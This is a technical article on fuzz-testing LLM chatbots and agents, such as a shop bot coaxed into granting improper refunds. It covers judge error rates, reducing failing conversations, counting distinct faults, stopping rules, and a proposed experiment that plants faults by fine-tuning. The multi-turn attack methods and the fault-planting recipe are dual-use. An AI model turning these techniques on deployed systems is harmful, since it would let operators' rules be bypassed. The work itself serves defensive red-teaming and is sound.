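AFL records a finding when the operating system reports a crash. A chatbot that grants a refund against the shop's policy keeps running normally, so the tester has to supply the oracle, the rule for judging whether a run failed.

### Programs, rules and judges

The most reliable oracle is a program that inspects the environment after each session. For the shop, it could look like this:

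```
for each refund issued during the session:
    order = the order it belongs to
    if refund date − order date > 30 days, and no manager approved it:
        report a failure
```

The result of this check doesn't depend on how well the chatbot explained its decision. The check can also catch faults that don't appear in the transcript, such as the travel agent's wrong seat. But it misses promises that the chatbot doesn't carry out. If the chatbot writes "Your refund is approved" and never calls the refund tool, the database doesn't change, although the customer may reasonably expect the money.

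A program can also check rules about the order of events, such as "never cancel a booking before the customer confirms", if the session log records both events in a fixed format. Rules about wording are harder to check because, for example, a search for "refund" near "approved" would also flag "your refund can't be approved".

To check promises, the tester usually needs a *model judge*, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the chatbot broke a rule. The tester should give the judge a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot told the customer that it would pay a refund, and leave the date arithmetic to a program.

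### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models' verdicts with people's ratings of replies to harmful requests, most of which were disguised by some kind of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. One judge was right 45% of the time on a Llama model's replies to undisguised requests and 58% on a Gemma model's, so a tester can't assume that a judge validated on one chatbot will work on another.

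A tester can normally expect fewer errors than this, because the study covers only replies that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, and because the four judges are specialised models from 2024. Still, a positive verdict can be weak evidence of harm. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, or 22% (the paper's percentages for harmful and harmless are swapped).

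False positives are a particular problem for methods that make many attempts. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. On one model, it seemed the best of the attacks but came last after a correction for false positives. A fuzzer also makes thousands of attempts. If it rewards states that lead to findings, it will keep returning to conversations that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, so it should reward only confirmed failures.

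Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. For some requests in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A tester can measure this by changing only the judge on a fixed set of conversations. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses this design to compare eight ways of judging the same outputs, from searching for refusal phrases to giving GPT-4o four different sets of instructions.

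### What a 2% error rate does to rare failures

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 runs, and ten of them contain a real failure. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 |
| Other runs | 200 | 9,790 |

Only nine of the 209 flagged runs (about 4%) are real failures. The flags imply a failure rate of 2.09%, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%.

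Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula to correct for this kind of error. Applied to failures, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 0.9. *Specificity* is the share of runs without failures that it does not flag, here 0.98. The judge flags a share of 0.0209 of all runs, so the corrected failure rate is (0.0209 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.98 − 1), or about 0.1%.

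The formula works well for common failures, but for rare ones it needs a very precise value for specificity. If the tester measures the false-positive rate as 2.1% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate comes out slightly below zero. To estimate the true rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the tester would have to label about 97,000 ordinary runs by hand, which would take much longer than reading the 209 flagged runs.

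A second judge can shorten that list. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would cut the 200 false positives to four and keep eight of the nine real failures. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 100 false positives remain. The second judge doesn't help with the failure that the first one missed, and reading a random 200 of the unflagged runs has only about a 2% chance of finding it. This is a good reason to use a program to detect any failure that leaves a trace in the environment.

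### Reproducing a failure

A failure that a program or a person has confirmed is real even if it never happens again. The shop will want to know how often it happens, so the tester restores the conversation to the point just before the failure and samples the rest 20 more times. The original run shouldn't count towards the estimate, because the tester chose it because it failed. The tester should also resend the user's messages from the start and report both rates.

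If none of the 20 repeats fails, the failure may be rare. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 repeats. The tester should keep it on the list and note its low rate, especially if the consequences are serious.

### Reducing the conversation

A failing conversation from a fuzzer usually contains turns that had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the conversation has eight exchanges, and the customer talks about opening hours, gift cards and packaging as well as the late delivery. Testing all 255 possible selections of those exchanges 20 times each would take 5,100 runs.

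*Delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, takes far fewer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Split the input into parts.
2. Test each part on its own, then test the input with each part removed.
3. If a smaller version still fails, continue with that version.
4. If none does, split the input into smaller parts and try again.
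5. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

The result is *1-minimal*, which means that every remaining element is necessary. A different selection of elements might give a shorter failing input. For a conversation, the elements should be whole exchanges. In the example, the method might leave only the exchange about the late parcel, the agreement to count from the delivery date, and the request for a refund.

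The classic method assumes that the same input always gives the same result. If a shortened conversation still fails 60% of the time, a tester who runs it only once has a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that the deleted turn was necessary. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the examples in prompts, runs each version again to check the result. It labels the failure "preserved", "lost" or "unresolved", and counts unstable results as unresolved.

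A conversation fuzzer could base these verdicts on 20 runs. It would count a version as preserved if eight or more runs failed and as lost if three or fewer failed, and it would do another 20 runs if the number fell in between. With these limits, a version that fails 60% of the time counts as preserved in 98% of cases, and one that fails 5% of the time counts as lost in 98% of cases.

Reduction can also produce a conversation that triggers a different fault. *SEDCoT* (2026) points out that a pass/fail test ignores why the input failed. Suppose the tester deletes the concession about delivery dates, and the chatbot still grants the refund, but now because the customer mentioned a broken zip. The shortened conversation no longer demonstrates the original fault. The tester should save it as a separate finding and continue reducing the original.

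### Counting causes instead of conversations

A fuzzer can find the same fault hundreds of times. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), a language model learned to write two-turn tests that make another model fail. Against one target, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, all its tests followed one template, in which the user accuses the model of contradicting itself. Counting each test as a separate discovery would greatly exaggerate the number of distinct faults found.

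Ordinary fuzzing has the same problem of counting one bug as many. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's coverage rule counted as unique. They then applied the developers' later patches one by one and found that nine patches stopped all the crashes. Grouping the crashes by a hash of the functions running at the time was more accurate but still split each bug into about 46 groups on average. It also grouped crashes from different bugs together, since about 16% of the hashes for one bug's crashes also appeared among another bug's.

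The tester can adapt the patch method to conversations:

1. Group the reduced conversations by the rule they broke and the action the chatbot took.
2. Within each group, put together those that need the same earlier concessions.
3. Write a narrow fix for one conversation, such as an instruction to count from the order date whatever the customer argues.
4. Rerun the others with that fix. Those that stop failing probably share the cause.

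The fix has to be narrow because an instruction never to grant refunds would stop every refund failure, whatever its cause. The tester should also check that the chatbot still grants legitimate refunds.

Activation labels shouldn't be used to decide which failures are distinct if they also guided the search. A fuzzer that keeps conversations with new labels will collect failures with many labels. If the identifier wrongly splits one state into several, one fault may appear under 25 labels, and the activation-guided fuzzer will seem to have found 25 faults.

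MemLock is a version of the fuzzer AFL that also looks for inputs that use more memory. Its developers reported that it found more unique crashes than other fuzzers. In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reran it on three programs and traced the crashes to their causes. MemLock found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but they came from only three bugs, while AFL found four. They suggest that MemLock's extra feedback may have inflated the number of unique crashes per bug.

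### When to stop

Discoveries become rarer as a campaign goes on, but the time since the last one poorly predicts when the next will come. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran AFL on an image library and found that an estimate based on that time could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. He suggests estimating how many program paths or states the fuzzer missed with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample missed.

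The *Good-Turing estimator* uses the species seen exactly once:

chance that the next run finds something new ≈ (states seen in exactly one run) / (number of runs)

If a campaign has 2,000 runs and 60 states have each appeared in only one run, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. Each of those states was new when it appeared and hasn't returned, which suggests that states this rare still turn up in about 3% of runs. In Böhme's example, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24.

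A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered states as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of states seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 60 states have been seen once and 30 twice, the estimate is 60 undiscovered states.

The first estimate can be too high for conversations, because one run can visit several new states. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the runs that contain at least one state seen in no other run. If the 60 rare states all came from 25 conversations, the estimated chance that the next run finds something new is 25/2,000, or 1.25%. The earlier 3% is then the expected number of new states per run, 0.03. On eight programs, with a fuzzer that didn't use feedback, their method's typical error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's.

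A more serious problem is that the estimator assumes every run comes from the same distribution, but a greybox fuzzer changes the distribution whenever it saves a seed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this *adaptive bias*. Before the fuzzer has saved a conversation in which the chatbot counts from the delivery date, perhaps one mutant in 10,000 gets the chatbot to call an exception fair. Afterwards, it may be one in 20. An estimate based mainly on the earlier runs would be far too low.

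Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for this situation. One gave values more than 1,000 times too low on average, while the other two were typically 30 to 70 times too high. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a proposal to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice, when the bias may be small. They have not published results.

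A simpler approach is to freeze the queue. The tester stops adding seeds, fixes the chance of choosing each one, and runs another 500 conversations. If five reach a state the campaign hadn't seen, the current rate of discovery is about 1%. The tester can then decide whether that rate justifies continuing. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. For conversations, the limit could be one new state per GPU hour.

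A chatbot can be unsafe even when the rate of discovery is low. An identifier that gives every conversation the same label will stop finding new states after the first run. Even with a good identifier, the chatbot may fail once in 1,000 replies from a state that the fuzzer has visited many times. If none of the 500 frozen runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for that mix of conversations is still about 0.6%. Böhme notes that such estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the mutation operators never produce a customer who switches to Serbian halfway through, the estimate doesn't cover those conversations.

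### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether activation states help a fuzzer find more failures in conversations. The experiment would change only the fuzzer's state identifier. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) explains why a new fuzzer needs this kind of comparison with the fuzzer it builds on. Otherwise, unrelated software differences could account for the result.

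| Identifier | Label after each turn | What it could mean if activations do no better |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always the same, and the fuzzer keeps 5% of mutants at random | State feedback doesn't help |
| Turn number | 1, 2, 3 and so on | The hash mostly tracks length |
| Random label | Labels from a trial run with activations, shuffled | Any gain comes from how many seeds the fuzzer keeps |
| Output text embedding | Nearest stored vector for the chatbot's text | The text is enough |
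| Tool sequence | The last two tool calls | The agent's actions are enough |
| Activation hash | Nearest stored 128-bit code | – |

The text embedding is the most important baseline because it doesn't require the model's weights. The tool sequence is also a serious baseline, since VeriGrey completed more planted tasks with tool-call feedback than without it.

The fuzzer reads the activation after a fixed question, and that question may reveal more about the state than the conversation does. The text version should therefore embed both the chatbot's answer to the same question and its latest reply. The tester should set the thresholds so that the text and activation identifiers produce similar numbers of states in a trial run. The tester should also remove the ranges for the chance of "yes" from the queue rule proposed earlier, because they would give every version a second measure of progress.

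#### Targets with known faults

The targets should be small agents built on an open model, with tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. To plant a fault, the tester can fine-tune the model on conversations where it grants an improper refund only after certain events happen in a certain order. The training data should also include many conversations where one event is missing and the model refuses. Each event should be worded in many ways, so that the fault depends on what has happened and not on a particular phrase.

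Planted faults may be misleadingly easy to find. Schloegel and colleagues note that artificial bugs in ordinary programs tend to be shallow, and planting a fault by fine-tuning might leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. Some targets should therefore have natural faults. Magma, a benchmark for ordinary fuzzers, puts back real bugs that developers had fixed. The equivalent here is a version of an agent from before its developers fixed a known failure.

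A reasonable set would be ten targets:

- six with planted faults that need two, three or four events
- two with natural faults that depend on earlier turns
- two with faults that a single message can trigger at any time

State labels shouldn't help much with the last two, so a large gain there would suggest a mistake in the set-up. The people who calibrate the identifier shouldn't know what the faults are, and at least half the faults should be unrelated to the calibration questions. If the calibration questions were about refunds, for example, one fault could make the agent email a customer's address to a stranger.

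Before the main experiment, the tester should run the fuzzer with perfect labels, which is possible because the tester knows which events lead to each planted fault. If perfect labels don't speed up the search, the tester can't use these targets to judge activation labels.

#### Repeats and measurements

Klees and colleagues show that a single run can be misleading. On one program, a run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. The results also depended on the starting seeds. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file, but only 24 from a small set of real files, almost the same as AFL's 23. The conversation experiment should therefore use at least two sets of seeds, such as ordinary customer chats and a single greeting, and give every identifier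 the same seeds.

Many fuzzing studies use too few trials. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found that 55% had fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment and 63% had no statistical test. Researchers usually use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of results. With three trials per set, it can't reach significance at the 5% level even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other.

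Thirty campaigns per identifier on each target would be a good number. Suppose a campaign with activations finds the fault sooner than one with text embeddings 71% of the time, the standard Meng and colleagues used for a substantial difference. Thirty campaigns of each would detect that difference about 80% of the time, while ten of each would detect it less than 40% of the time.

The main outcome should be the time until the fuzzer first triggers the known fault, as confirmed by a program that checks the environment. A campaign that never finds the fault should be recorded as taking longer than the budget, because leaving it out would favour an identifier that succeeds quickly or not at all. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software inside devices, also reports how many different bugs each fuzzer finds and how consistently it finds them across trials. The number of states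 isn't a useful outcome, because each identifier defines states differently.

If some faults require a model judge, people should label a sample from every version of the fuzzer without knowing which version produced it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows in simulations that uncorrected judge scores can make groups appear to differ when they don't. This could easily happen here if one identifier led to longer conversations and the judge flagged long conversations more often.

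#### Equal compute

Each campaign should get the same computing time, including all the time the identifier needs. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers in which the new fuzzer got extra preparation time, and another in which each fuzzer got the same number of runs, which favours slow fuzzers.

Suppose a campaign has four GPU hours and each conversation takes two seconds of GPU time. Without labels, the fuzzer can run 7,200 conversations. If calibration takes 20 minutes and reading the activations adds 0.3 seconds per conversation, the activation version can run about 5,740, or 20% fewer, and has to make up the difference through better choices. With six identifiers, ten targets and 30 campaigns for each combination, the full experiment would take 7,200 GPU hours.

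The tester should also plot the results against the number of conversations. If activation states do better on that plot but not on the plot against time, the labels contain useful information but take too long to read. A faster way to read them, perhaps from a stored cache, might then be worth trying.

#### Results for and against activations

The strongest evidence for activation labels would be that a fuzzer using them finds both natural and planted faults sooner than one using text embeddings, given the same time budget. A gain on planted faults alone could come from traces left by fine-tuning. Beating only the fuzzer without labels would be weak evidence, since turn numbers or shuffled labels might produce the same gain.

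The tester should report a confidence interval for the chance that an activation campaign beats a text campaign, because an experiment that finds no significant difference might still have missed a modest gain. If perfect labels clearly help and the interval runs from 45% to 55%, activations add little that the text doesn't already provide. If it runs from 40% to 75%, the experiment needs more campaigns. Even a clear negative result would apply only to the layers, fixed questions and hashes tested, so the tester should share the saved activations to let others test different ones.
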